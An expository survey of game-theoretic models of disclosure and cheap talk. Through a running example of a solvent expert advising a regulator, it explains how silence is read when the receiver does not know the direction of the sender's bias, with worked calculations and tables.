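# Credible disclosure when the receiver does not know which way the sender is biased

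## How evidence and talk work when the bias is known

An expert knows how dangerous an industrial solvent is, and an official must decide how strictly to regulate it. The official wants a rule that fits the danger, but the expert may prefer a stricter or laxer one. She earns more under strict rules if she consults for a company that sells ventilation equipment, and more under lax rules if the solvent's maker pays her. The official has no laboratory, so he learns about the danger only from her. With each report, he has to ask what someone with her interests would have told him if the facts had been different.

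Game theorists call this a problem of strategic communication, and two results from the early 1980s still organise the field. The first concerns evidence that the expert can withhold but cannot fake, and shows that under the right conditions the official learns the whole truth. The second concerns talk that nobody can check, which gives him a rough idea at best. Both results assume that the official knows whether the expert leans toward strict rules or lax ones, though in practice he may well not.

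The expert is the *sender* and the official is the *receiver*. The sender knows the *state* θ, here the danger of the solvent, which runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as it could be). The receiver chooses an *action* a, here the strictness of the rule, measured on the same scale so that the best rule for the receiver is a = θ. The sender wants the action θ + b, where b is her *bias*. A sender with a positive b is an *overstater*, who gains if the official thinks the danger somewhat greater than it is, and one with a negative b is an *understater*.

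Models usually assume squared-error losses, so the official loses (a − θ)² and the expert loses (a − θ − b)². The official's best action is then always the average of the states he still thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. Most of the arithmetic below uses only this fact.

An *equilibrium* consists of a strategy for each party and beliefs for the receiver, such that neither party gains by doing something different. Wolitzky (2024) lists the conditions in *Lecture 4*, course notes from MIT. The sender picks the message that serves her best in every state, given how the receiver will respond. The receiver takes the action that serves him best after every message, given what he then believes. His beliefs follow from her strategy by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. These conditions do not require honesty. The receiver can end up badly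 informed, but he knows the sender's strategy and allows for it, so he does not err in the same direction on average. Bayes' rule does not determine what he would believe after a message the sender never sends, so theorists have to add an assumption about it.

### Evidence the sender can hide but cannot forge

In *verifiable disclosure*, the expert has test results that the official can check. She can hand over all, some or none of them, but she cannot invent any. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) make essentially the same argument about it. A message in these models is a set of possibilities that must contain the truth. "The danger is 0.6" is a set with one member, "the danger is at least 0.5" is a vaguer set, and silence is equivalent to "the danger is somewhere between 0 and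 1". In Grossman's example, the seller of a one-ounce diamond may say that it weighs at least half an ounce, but not that it weighs two ounces.

Now suppose the official knows that this expert is an overstater, so high danger supports her case. The solvent's danger level is equally likely to be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Suppose first that she stays quiet at every level. The official then learns nothing and sets the rule at the average, 0.5.

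1. At danger 1 she can do better by showing her results, because the official then sets the rule at 1. So she shows them. Silence now comes only from the four lower levels, whose average is 0.375.
2. At danger 0.75, silence would get her 0.375 and proof gets her 0.75. She shows her results here too, and the average behind silence drops to 0.25.
3. At danger 0.5 she faces the same choice between 0.25 and 0.5. Once she discloses, silence is worth 0.125.
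4. At danger 0.25 she discloses as well. Only the harmless solvent is left, and the official who hears nothing sets the rule at 0.

Economists call this chain of reasoning *unraveling*. By the end, the official takes silence as the worst possible news for the expert's case, and he knows the state whether or not she speaks.

The five levels are only for illustration, and the general proof covers any number of states and any positive bias. In equilibrium an overstater never ends up with an action below the true state θ, because she could always prove the state exactly, and θ is closer to her ideal of θ + b than any lower action is. The official's response to any message, even a vague one, must therefore be at least as high as every state in which she sends it. But his response is also the average of those states, and an average can be at least as high as every member of a group only if all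 the members are equal. Each message therefore comes from a single state. Milgrom's proof makes this comparison of averages for a salesman who wants to sell as many units as he can, and he names a regulated firm facing its regulator as another case of the same game.

The expert cannot gain by being vague because of how the official interprets vague statements. In Grossman's example, a seller has a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. A seller who announces "at least six" must have exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. The buyer assumes the worst that the statement allows, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the seller can do no better than to state the true number. Grossman's buyers deal with the seller only once, but they don't need a track record because they can work out which sellers would want to stay quiet. Under his assumptions,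 a law requiring sellers to disclose would add nothing to a law against lying.

An overstater needs only evidence that sets a lower bound. Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) gives the example of a pianist who can prove that she plays at least this well by playing, but cannot prove that she plays no better, since she might be holding back. That is enough for someone who wants to look skilled. Similarly, the argument above requires only that the expert who wants strict rules can prove the solvent is at least this dangerous. If the solvent's maker paid her, such evidence would be nearly useless for unraveling, because she would need to prove that the solvent is at most this dangerous.

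A weaker notion of equilibrium also allows an outcome in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman shows him and the salesman, expecting that, shows him nothing useful. Milgrom sets this outcome aside as unnatural because it requires a buyer who would refuse to look at precise and relevant proof. Milgrom therefore uses a stricter notion of equilibrium, in which the buyer must respond sensibly to every report, including those he did not expect.

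The other assumptions are harder to accept. Claims have to be easy to check. Grossman's counterexample is a doctor who could establish his contribution to the study of ulcers only by giving the patient four years of medical school. The official also has to know that the expert has the evidence. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". If the expert might have run no tests, the official can no longer treat her silence as proof that the solvent is harmless. Limited attention matters too. When Milgrom lets the buyer take in only k pieces of data out of a larger number, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest he was shown.

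A further condition is that the receiver can fine-tune his response. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which he cannot. Quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the buyer takes a product with its add-on only if he expects quality of at least 0.75. In one version, the seller earns money only from that package. He can then offer the same evidence, "at least 0.5", for every quality in the upper half. The average of that half is 0.75, so the buyer takes the package. A seller with quality 0.6 would lose the sale by proving it, and a seller with quality 0.9 sells the package either way. Full revelation remains an equilibrium in this game, so withholding is possible but not certain. An official who can only ban or permit is in much the same position as that buyer, and even a sender known to overstate may withhold something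 from him.

### Talk that costs nothing

Much of what an expert tells an official is not backed by test results. She may say the solvent is very dangerous, for example, and he cannot check. Talk is *cheap*, in the technical sense, when messages are free to send and the sender can use any of them in any state. Grossman gives the example of a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world," which is too vague to verify. In his model, a seller who will not guarantee a claim counts as having said nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still convey some information if the two parties want roughly similar things.

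If the expert's bias is zero, she has no reason to mislead the official, and there is an equilibrium in which she tells him everything. If she wants the strictest possible rule in every state, he learns nothing from her, because if two statements led to different rules, she would always make the one that led to the stricter rule. Thomas Schelling drew this contrast between shared and opposed interests in 1960, and Wolitzky traces Crawford and Sobel's model to the question of what happens between these extremes.

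Suppose the bias is small and positive, say 0.1, and the official knows it. He cannot correct for it by subtracting 0.1 from the number the expert reports. If she reports θ + 0.1, he arrives at θ, but she would rather have θ + 0.1 and can get it by reporting θ + 0.2. If he subtracts 0.2, she adds another 0.1, and so on. The size of the discount has little to do with the problem. Any code in which each state has its own message lets the expert choose among all possible rules, and she picks the one that is 0.1 too strict.

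But if only a few rules are available and they lie far apart, the sender may have no reason to exaggerate, because the next rule up could overshoot what she wants by more than the current one falls short.

Here is the standard example. The state is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, both parties have squared-error losses, and the bias is 0.1. The expert has two messages, "low" for states below some cutoff c and "high" for states above it. On hearing "low" the official takes the average of the states from 0 to c, which is c/2. On hearing "high" he takes (1 + c)/2. For this to be an equilibrium, an expert whose state is exactly c has to be indifferent between the messages, so her ideal action must lie halfway between the two rules:

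c + 0.1 = ½ [ c/2 + (1 + c)/2 ] = c/2 + 0.25

The solution is a cutoff of c = 0.3, with rules of 0.15 and 0.65. At state 0.3, the expert wants a rule of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each, so her loss is 0.0625 either way. At 0.2 she wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so she says "low". At 0.5 she wants 0.6, so she says "high". Just under the cutoff, at 0.29, she wants 0.39. A rule of 0.15 is much too lax for her, but 0.65 is slightly further from what she wants, so she truthfully says "low".

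The "low" category narrows the state to an interval of length 0.3, while "high" leaves one of length 0.7. The official therefore learns more from this expert when she reports low danger, against her bias.

A third category would not fit, because the indifference condition makes each category wider than the one below it by 4b (0.4 here). With three categories, the extra widths alone would total 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the whole scale has length 1. The table below shows the same calculation for other biases. The last column is the official's average squared error in the most informative equilibrium, which would be zero if he knew the state.

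| Bias | Most categories possible | Cutoffs | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

With two categories, the cutoff is 0.5 − 2b, which reaches zero at a bias of 0.25. At that bias or above, talk conveys nothing. An expert with a harmless solvent and a bias of 0.25 wants a rule of 0.25. The official would set 0 if he knew the truth and 0.5 if he knew nothing, and both are equally far from what she wants. With any larger bias, she strictly prefers to leave him ignorant. A higher cutoff would not help, because an expert whose state lies just below any cutoff above 0 would rather say "high" than "low", so the official could not take "high" to mean that the state is above the cutoff.

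Crawford and Sobel proved the general version for a broad class of preferences and probabilities. In every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which interval the state lies in. The number of intervals has an upper limit, and there is an equilibrium for every number from one up to that limit. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof, gave a counterexample to them and supplied a correct proof. The theorem still holds, but it depends on a continuous state. Wolitzky points out that if there are only a few separate danger levels and the bias is small compared with the gaps between them, full honesty is an equilibrium again, because the expert cannot distort the truth by only a little.

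One equilibrium is always uninformative. If the official ignores everything the expert says, she may as well talk at random, and if she talks at random, he is right to ignore her. Game theorists call this *babbling*, and it is an equilibrium even when the two have identical interests. Crawford and Sobel argued informally for the equilibrium with the most categories. Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel later gave that choice some support with a test that Sobel's survey describes. An equilibrium passes if the sender in the lowest state would not gain by revealing that state, if she could. In the example with bias 0.1, an expert with a harmless solvent wants a rule of 0.1. Babbling fails the test because it gives her 0.5, and she would rather reveal that the solvent is harmless and get 0. The two-category equilibrium passes because it gives her 0.15, which she prefers to 0.

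Wolitzky motivates it by saying that a sender who leans upward can credibly "confess" to the lowest state. The official believes her because he knows she would never make that up. This seems reasonable, but it assumes he knows which way she is biased.

The expert is also worse off when the official can't take her at her word. Before she learns the state, her expected loss is the official's average squared error plus b², where b is her bias. With a bias of 0.1, her expected loss is about 0.041 in the two-category equilibrium, but would be 0.01 if she could commit to telling the truth. Without that commitment, she would exaggerate to an official who believed her, because once she knows the state, she gains by doing so.

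### Which way to correct

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats the two models as the ends of a scale, where lying is impossible at one end and carries no burden at the other. They differ most when the conflict of interest is large, because evidence still unravels completely while cheap talk conveys nothing. In between, lying is possible but carries some burden, such as the risk of fines or the work of falsifying figures, and the sender inflates almost every claim. The receiver expects this and discounts the claims, so nobody is fooled. The sender still inflates because the receiver would discount a truthful claim too, and infer a state lower than the real one. Near the highest states, the sender runs out of larger claims to make, so senders in different high states make the same ones.

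The official corrects downward in all of these cases because the sender is known to overstate. If she is known to understate, every step is reversed. She shows evidence of low danger first, and the official eventually reads her silence as danger 1. If her bias is −0.1 and she can only talk, the cutoff moves from 0.3 to 0.7 and the rules become 0.35 and 0.85. An official who hears "high" should therefore set the rule at 0.65 if the ventilation company pays her and at 0.85 if the solvent's maker does.

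The official needs to know slightly less about the expert's bias when she can present evidence than when she can only talk. Mezzetti (2020), in *Manipulative Disclosure*, uses the same squared-error losses and shows that verifiable disclosure still reveals everything when the official is unsure how strong the bias is, as long as everyone knows its sign. With cheap talk, he needs to know both the sign and the size, because the cutoff depends on the size. Mezzetti notes that both literatures normally assume the expert's preferences are well known, which suits many situations but not all. For example, a customer looking at washing machines may have no idea whether the salesman earns more on brand A or on brand B. An official who does not know who pays the expert has the same problem, and when she says nothing, he cannot tell whether to set the rule at 0 or at 1.

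## What it means not to know the direction of a bias

The official who hears nothing cannot choose between a rule of 0 and a rule of 1 because he does not know whether the expert wants a stricter or a laxer rule than the danger calls for. He may still know that she ran the tests, that her results are genuine and that somebody pays her.

Mezzetti makes this exact by treating the bias b as a second thing that the expert knows and the official does not. The official knows only that b lies between a lowest value b_L and a highest value b_H, and how probable the values in between are. The direction of the bias is unknown when

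b_L < 0 < b_H

If b_L is zero or more, he knows that she leans toward strict rules, if she leans at all. If b_H is zero or less, he knows that she leans toward lenient rules, if at all. When the range includes both negative and positive values, two experts with very different findings can want the same rule. For example, an expert who has found a danger of 0.4 and has a bias of +0.2 wants a rule of 0.6, and so does an expert who has found a danger of 0.8 and has a bias of −0.2.

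The direction of the bias is unknown whenever the official considers both directions possible, even if he thinks one is much more likely. If he is 95% sure that the ventilation company pays her, but thinks it might be the solvent's maker, the direction is still unknown. His average error can still be small. In the simplest version of Mezzetti's model, where every bias in the range is equally likely and the state has no upper or lower limit, that error falls to zero as b_L rises to zero.

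### When only the size is unknown

Suppose the official knows that the ventilation company pays the expert, but not how much, so her bias could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Mezzetti shows that evidence still reveals everything in this case. This follows from the proof for a known overstater, which requires only that the expert never accept a rule below the danger she could prove. That is true for every bias b of zero or more. If an expert who found a danger of 0.4 got a rule of 0.6, another expert showing the same evidence must have found a danger above 0.6, and she would do better to prove it.

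Only the direction of the bias matters here. An official who hears "between 0.4 and 0.9" sets the rule at 0.4 whether the bias is 0.01 or 0.5.

The argument fails when the bias is negative. An expert who has found a danger of 0.8 and has a bias of −0.2 has no reason to correct a rule of 0.6, because that is the rule they want. Mezzetti proves that full disclosure is never an equilibrium when the bias could be either positive or negative.

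In *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) explain more generally why a constant sign helps. To discourage vagueness, the receiver has to attribute each vague message to a "worst case type", a sender whom no other possible sender of that message would want to be mistaken for. For a known overstater, this is the sender with the lowest state that fits the message. When the direction is unknown, there may be no such type. In their "hidden bias" example, the receiver chooses between policies A and B, and the sender has evidence for one of them and a bias toward one of them. A sender who favours A but has evidence for B would like to be mistaken for one who favours B but has evidence for A, and vice versa. If the receiver attributes silence to either of them, the other gains by staying silent. Full disclosure is possible in this example only if the receiver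 can punish silence by keeping the status quo, which has to be at least as good for him as choosing at random and worse for the sender than the policy she likes least.

Not knowing the size of the sender's bias is harmless to the receiver only if the sender cannot forge evidence. *Truth and Deception* (2026) models a sender who can distort a report at a cost and whose benefit from doing so is uncertain. The receiver can allow for the average distortion, but variation around that average adds noise to the report. This noise matters more when the market price responds strongly to the report.

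### Other things a receiver may doubt

The direction of an expert's bias is separate from her honesty, which concerns how she acts on what she wants. In Mezzetti's model nobody can lie, yet the official still fails to learn the truth. He may also wonder whether the expert is disinterested or paid by the ventilation company, and still know the direction of any bias. Her possible biases are then 0 and, say, 0.2, so the known-sign result applies. Truthful reporting does not necessarily reveal an expert's bias either. *Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2017) studies an adviser whose skill and integrity are both in doubt. If she cares enough about her reputation, she may report truthfully, but the decision maker then learns only about her skill. He learns about her bias as well only in an equilibrium with some misreporting.

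A receiver's doubt about whether the sender has any evidence looks more like not knowing the direction of her bias, because it also makes silence ambiguous. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) showed that, when the receiver has this doubt, a sender who wants to look as good as possible discloses only results above some threshold. If her result is below it, she stays silent, and the receiver can't tell her apart from a sender who has no evidence.

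The five danger levels are again equally likely, and an overstater wants the strictest rule she can get. This time there is an even chance that she ran no tests and so must stay silent. In equilibrium she hides results of 0 and 0.25 and shows the rest, and the official sets a rule of about 0.39 when she is silent. Silence gets her a stricter rule than showing 0.25 would, but a laxer one than showing 0.5 would. If the chance that she ran tests rises to 90%, she hides only a result of 0, and the rule after silence falls to about 0.18.

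Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, extend this to a wide range of preferences and find that, except in knife-edge cases, the sender hides some results. Which ones she hides depends on how closely her wishes follow the facts. In the example with even chances, an expert with a modest bias of 0.15 hides only the result of 0.25, and the rule is about 0.46 if she stays silent. If the solvent is harmless, she wants a rule of 0.15. Silence would set the rule about 0.31 too high, while disclosure would set it at 0, which is only 0.15 too low, so she reveals that the solvent is harmless. Similarly, Hummel and colleagues expect company managers who only want a high share price to hide their worst news, and those whose interests roughly match the investors' to hide moderately bad news but disclose the worst.

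In all these examples the official still knows which way to correct, and silence moves his estimate down from 0.5. If the expert could prove that she had run tests, unraveling would start again, but that proof would not help if the official did not know the direction of her bias. Gao (2024), in *Essays on Communication and Signaling*, studies a sender who is known to have a piece of evidence and can only show it or withhold it. Some evidence still stays hidden, because senders with opposite aims withhold opposite findings.

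The sender may instead be the one in doubt, unsure what the receiver wants, as the economists Philip Bond and Yao Zeng describe in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest*. A politician deciding whether to publish old tax returns may not know whether voters want to see a high income, as a sign of success, or a low one, which would excuse the low taxes he is known to have paid. This doubt stops unraveling only if senders also dislike risk, because otherwise one can still rank them by the payoff they expect from disclosing. Risk-averse senders with extreme facts keep quiet because they face the widest spread of reactions, while those with middling facts disclose. The solvent expert does not have this doubt, since she knows that the official wants a rule that fits the danger.

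Finally, the expert and the official may want the same thing but disagree about the facts. In *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009), they start from different prior beliefs, and each knows the other's. Suppose that before any tests the expert expects the danger to be 0.4 higher than the official does. After seeing the same result, each gives it weight ρ and the prior belief weight 1 − ρ, so they still differ by 0.4(1 − ρ). The gap is 0.2 if the evidence is weak and deserves a weight of 0.5, and 0.04 if it is strong and deserves 0.9. While the gap lasts, she has the same reasons to withhold results as an expert with a bias of that size. Conclusive evidence would close the gap, but it would not reduce a bias that comes from a consulting fee.

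### Bias relative to an action and an audience

Many senders have motives that favor opposite reports. Mezzetti's example is a rating agency that discovers bad news about a large company. The agency protects its reputation by reporting the news, but it may win the company's business by glossing over it. The receiver needs to know the balance of the two motives.

The official can sometimes work out the direction of the expert's bias even if it changes with the evidence. Suppose he knows that she wants a rule of strictness 0.15 + 0.7θ when the danger is θ. She then wants more strictness than the facts support when the danger is below 0.5, and less when it is above. Gao proves that a sender of this kind reveals everything, because the receiver knows how the direction of her bias depends on the evidence.

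The result depends on how much the rule she wants changes with the danger. An expert who always wants a rule of 0.5 is just as easy to understand, but she can withhold every result. The official then sets the rule at the average, 0.5, which is what she wants. Hummel and colleagues call such senders "conservative". When both parties' ideal actions are straight-line functions of the state and cross somewhere, full disclosure is the only equilibrium if the sender's ideal action moves more than half as much as the receiver's and he knows that she has the evidence. If hers moves less than half as much, there are also equilibria in which she withholds some of the evidence.

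In other cases the balance depends on something the receiver cannot see. Suppose the expert in Che and Kartik's model, who believes the danger is 0.4 higher than the official does, also receives a fee from the solvent's maker that biases her by −0.1. Her net bias is 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1 after weak tests and 0.04 − 0.1 = −0.06 after strong ones. If she stays silent and the official does not know how strong her tests were, he cannot tell which way she is biased, even though he knows her opinion and who pays her.

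A sender may also want different audiences to believe different things. A firm may want investors to expect high cash flows and the tax authority to expect low ones, so the direction of its bias depends on the audience. If it reports to each separately, and they do not share what they hear, each knows the sign of the firm's bias toward it. Both then learn the truth, by Mezzetti's known-sign result. A public report reaches both, so the firm has to trade one gain against the other. Outsiders who do not know how it weighs the two gains do not know the direction of its bias.

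Naming the audience is still not enough to determine the direction of a sender's bias if she cares about what the audience thinks as well as what it does. Suppose the expert's laboratory gets larger grants when the official believes the solvent is more dangerous, but she also owns shares in a factory that uses it. She would like him to believe in a danger 0.3 above the truth and to set a rule 0.1 below it, but she cannot have both because his rule equals his estimate. If she puts a weight w on the grants and 1 − w on the shares, and both losses are squared errors, she prefers a rule of θ + 0.4w − 0.1. This makes her an overstater if w is above a quarter and an understater if it is below. An official who knows about the grants and the shares but not w may therefore not know the direction of her bias.

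This is why a bias has to be a gap between actions, as in the definition of b. Gao derives the beliefs a sender wants from the actions she wants, and the two can differ a good deal when the receiver reacts more strongly to news than she thinks right. In Gao's example, a member of the press informs a follower who will support some level of government spending, from −1 (very austere) to 1 (very expansionary). Suppose the follower moves three times as far as she thinks the facts justify. If the facts justify 0.3, he would support 0.9, so she would rather he believed 0.1. If they justify −0.3, she would rather he believed −0.1. She wants to pull him down in one case and up in the other, although she has no leaning toward austerity or expansion. If she also had a private stake in higher spending and he knew it, that would guarantee full disclosure if he moved less than twice as far as she thinks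 right, but not when he moves three times as far.

The sender in *Disliking to disagree* (Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann, 2026) has no preferred action and only wants the receiver to think that the two of them agree. They start from different beliefs, and she may or may not have evidence. She shows a result only if it would leave their opinions close enough together, and these results tend to support whichever of them was more confident at the start. She hides extreme results at both ends, so no value of b describes her. A receiver who hears nothing has to allow for a very high state, a very low one, and the possibility that she has no evidence.

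## What silence means when the sender could want either thing

Suppose the solvent expert has one test report, which she can either hand over whole or keep to herself. The official knows she has it but doesn't know whether the ventilation company or the solvent's maker pays her.

A small example shows why the official can't tell what the expert's silence means. Suppose the danger is either 0.4 or 0.6. An overstater with a bias of +0.2 and a report of 0.4 wants a rule of 0.6. An understater with a bias of −0.2 and a report of 0.6 wants a rule of 0.4. Each would like the official to mistake her for the other. If the expert says nothing, the official must set a rule between 0.4 and 0.6. In that range, the overstater prefers any rule above 0.4 to showing her report, and the understater prefers any rule below 0.6 to showing hers. So whatever rule he sets after silence, at least one of them prefers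 to stay silent.

The two don't need to coordinate. Only one expert exists, and the other is just a possibility that the official cannot rule out.

### Working out the reading

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, sketch a model in which silence has an exact meaning. With probability L, the sender is an overstater, who wants the receiver's estimate to be as high as possible. Otherwise she is an understater, who wants it as low as possible. The full model also includes costs of showing or hiding evidence, and a chance that the sender has no evidence. This section leaves both out, so the only doubt is which way she is biased.

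The report shows a danger s, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. (In the paper the state is a yes-or-no matter and s is the probability of "yes", but the arithmetic is the same.) Let r be the rule that the official sets when he hears nothing. An overstater shows her report if s is above r and hides it if s is below. An understater does the opposite. Silence can therefore come from two places:

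- an overstater with a result below r, which has probability Lr, and whose result lies r/2 below r on average;
- an understater with a result above r, which has probability (1 − L)(1 − r), and whose result lies (1 − r)/2 above r on average.

The official's rule has to equal the average danger behind the silence, so the results below r and the results above it must pull equally hard:

Lr · r/2 = (1 − L)(1 − r) · (1 − r)/2

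Cancelling the halves and taking square roots gives

r = √(1 − L) / (√L + √(1 − L))

and adding up the two sources gives the chance that the expert stays silent, which simplifies to √(L(1 − L)). The equation has only one solution between 0 and 1, so there is only one equilibrium.

| Chance L that she is an overstater | Rule after silence | Chance of silence | Official's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
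| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.042 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.019 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the expert is equally likely to be biased in either direction, the official learns nothing about the danger from her silence and sets the rule he would have set without her. He still learns the exact danger in the half of cases where she shows her report, so his average squared error is half the 0.083 it would be without her. In those cases he doesn't need to know who pays her, because the report is genuine.

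### Why a small doubt goes a long way

The row for L = 0.99 is the surprising one, because the expert stays silent a tenth of the time even though the official is almost certain that the expert overstates.

Suppose we run the unraveling argument again with this one percent doubt, starting with every expert silent and a rule of 0.5. Overstaters with results above 0.5 speak up, as do understaters with results below it, and the average result among silent experts falls to about 0.26. When the rule drops to match, overstaters with results between 0.26 and 0.5 also speak up, but understaters in that range go quiet again. The average falls to 0.14, then 0.10, then 0.092, and settles at 0.091. If the expert were known to be an overstater, the average would fall to 0.

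Out of 1,000 such experts, about 90 overstaters hide results below 0.09, and about 9 understaters hide results above it. The overstaters' hidden results average less than 0.05, but the understaters' average about 0.55, which is high enough for nine of them to double the average for all the silent experts. Overstaters benefit from staying silent only because the receiver thinks a silent expert might be an understater.

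When the official has only a small doubt about which way the sender is biased, the chance of silence is roughly the square root of that doubt, so it falls slowly as the doubt shrinks. The official would have to be 99.99% sure of the direction for the chance of silence to fall to 1%.

The official still decides well on average when he has one percent of doubt. His average squared error is tiny, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the rare cases in which the expert is an understater. The errors in those cases can be large. If an understater hides a danger of 0.9, the official sets a rule of 0.09. Even a small doubt means that he is no longer guaranteed to learn the truth, and that he can no longer treat silence as proof of the lowest danger.

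Doubt about whether the expert has a report does almost as much damage as doubt about her bias. If the official knew that she was an overstater but saw a one percent chance that she had run no tests, the same kind of calculation would put the rule after silence at 0.0909 instead of 0.0913. The two numbers are close because an expert without a report pulls the average toward 0.5, and an understater with something to hide pulls it toward 0.55. As Gao points out, if the official has both doubts, silence has a third possible source. This changes how the official reads silence, but an expert who has a report still decides whether to disclose it by comparing that reading with what her report would get her.

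An expert gains most from silence when the official thinks her actual bias is unlikely. If everyone disclosed, the average rule would be 0.5 for both types of expert. At L = 0.9, overstaters get an average rule of 0.53 and understaters get 0.22. At L = 0.99, understaters get about 0.09. An understater whom nearly everybody takes for an overstater would do worse if she revealed her bias, because the official would then take her silence to mean that the danger is 1, and she would have to disclose everything.

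### When the expert's wishes follow the facts

Each expert in that model wants either the strictest or the laxest rule, regardless of the danger. Most real advisers' preferences probably depend partly on the danger, and that affects what they hide.

Suppose again that biases of +0.2 and −0.2 are equally likely and the danger can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that the official sets a rule of 0.5 after silence. An overstater who finds a danger of 0.3 wants a rule of 0.5, so she stays silent and gets it. One who finds 0.05 wants 0.25. Silence would put the rule 0.25 too high for her, while her report would put it only 0.2 too low, so she discloses it. Overstaters therefore hide results between 0.1 and 0.5, and understaters hide results between 0.5 and 0.9. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) reports the same pattern for experts with equal and opposite biases who may also be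 uninformed. These experts withhold evidence close to the expected state and disclose the extremes.

Silence also protects experts less when their biases are modest. If nine in ten experts are overstaters and the biases are still 0.2 either way, the rule after silence is about 0.13, compared with 0.25 for single-minded experts. The expert stays silent 16% of the time, compared with 30%. A modest understater shows the official her most alarming results, so those results no longer raise the average among cases where the expert is silent.

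When the sender is equally likely to be an overstater or an understater, any rule from 0.4 to 0.6 works after silence, not just 0.5. If the official sets 0.45, for example, overstaters hide results from 0.05 to 0.45 and understaters hide results from 0.45 to 0.85, so the average hidden result is 0.45, as he assumed. What silence means here therefore depends partly on what the two sides expect it to mean, not just on the facts of the situation.

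### Gao's theorem

Gao proves a general version, in which the sender's private preference can lie anywhere in a range and what she wants can depend strongly or weakly on the facts. The sender cannot tell the receiver about her leanings.

The theorem's main condition is that some sender, in some state, wants a lower action than any the receiver would take on seeing the evidence, and another wants a higher action than any he would take. The official's rules run from 0 to 1. An understater who finds the solvent harmless wants a rule below 0, and an overstater who finds a danger of 1 wants a rule above 1. With a fixed bias, the condition is therefore b_L < 0 < b_H, which is the definition of an unknown direction. The theorem also requires the evidence to lie in a bounded range, and each party to have a single favourite action and to like other actions less the further they are from it in either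 direction.

Under these conditions, the receiver's action after silence always lies strictly between the lowest and highest actions that the evidence could justify. Senders withhold some evidence that would justify a higher action and some that would justify a lower one, which Gao calls *bidirectional pooling*. Every kind of sender withholds something, except possibly one whose favourite action matches the receiver's at exactly the state the receiver infers from silence.

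The reasoning is similar to the L = 0.99 case. If the official took silence to mean danger 0, understaters with slightly higher results would keep quiet, so the average danger behind silence would be above 0 and he would be wrong. Taking silence to mean danger 1 fails in the same way because of the overstaters. His reading must therefore lie between 0 and 1, and wherever it lies, overstaters with results just below it and understaters with results just above it would rather he believe it than the truth. Gao shows that at least one such reading exists and notes that there may be several.

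### Which news stays hidden

Gao's example of the journalist and her follower shows how the hidden part changes with the receiver's sensitivity. A number θ, equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, represents the facts about the economy. The journalist wants spending of θ + p, where p is her private stake in higher or lower spending. The follower does not know p, which also lies between −1 and 1. If she publishes the facts, he supports spending of cθ, with no cap, so the follower who moves three times as far as she thinks right has c = 3. If she publishes nothing, he supports spending of 0, because the setup is symmetrical around 0.

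Take a journalist with a stake of +0.3.

At c = 1, she publishes all news that favours spending and withholds only news between −0.6 and 0. If the news is −0.4, she wants spending of −0.1. Silence leads to spending of 0 and publication to −0.4, so she stays silent. If the news is −0.8, she wants spending of −0.5. Publication leads to −0.8, which is closer to what she wants than 0 is, so she publishes even though the news goes against her stake.

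At c = 2, the follower always reacts to bad news more strongly than the sender wants, so she publishes everything that favours her stake and hides everything that goes against it.

At c = 3, she also starts to hide big news in her favour. When the news is 0.8, she wants spending of 1.1, but the follower would support 2.4, which is further from what she wants than 0 is. She publishes only news between 0 and 0.6.

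In general, a journalist changes her decision when the size of the news reaches 2|p| / |2 − c|. Gao prints this cutoff as 2x/c, where x is the stake, but that matches the payoffs only at c = 1. Averaging over all possible stakes and ignoring the small noise in Gao's version gives the following.

| Follower's sensitivity c | Hidden by a journalist with p = +0.3 | Chance that news of size 0.1 gets out | Chance that news of size 0.9 gets out | Share of all news hidden |
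|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 to 0 | 52.5% | 72.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | everything below 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | everything below 0 or above 0.6 | 47.5% | 27.5% | 62.5% |

Senders who care about the facts about as much as the receiver does disclose big news and hide mildly unwelcome news, while senders who are much less sensitive to the facts than the receiver hide big news. Gao's formal condition holds in this example only for c below 2. At c = 3 it fails because the follower's reactions range from −3 to 3, while the journalist's wishes range only from −2 to 2. The journalist still hides evidence on both sides in that case, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

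The switch at c = 2 is equivalent to the one-half rule of Hummel and colleagues, since a sender whose wishes move half as much as the receiver's faces a receiver with c = 2. Their explanation compares two gaps. When the news gets bigger by some amount, the gap between the journalist's wish and the result of silence grows by that amount, while the gap between the wish and the follower's larger reaction grows by c − 1 times that amount. The first gap grows faster if c is below 2, and the second if c is above 2, so for big enough news the journalist finds silence worse in the first case and overreaction worse in the second.

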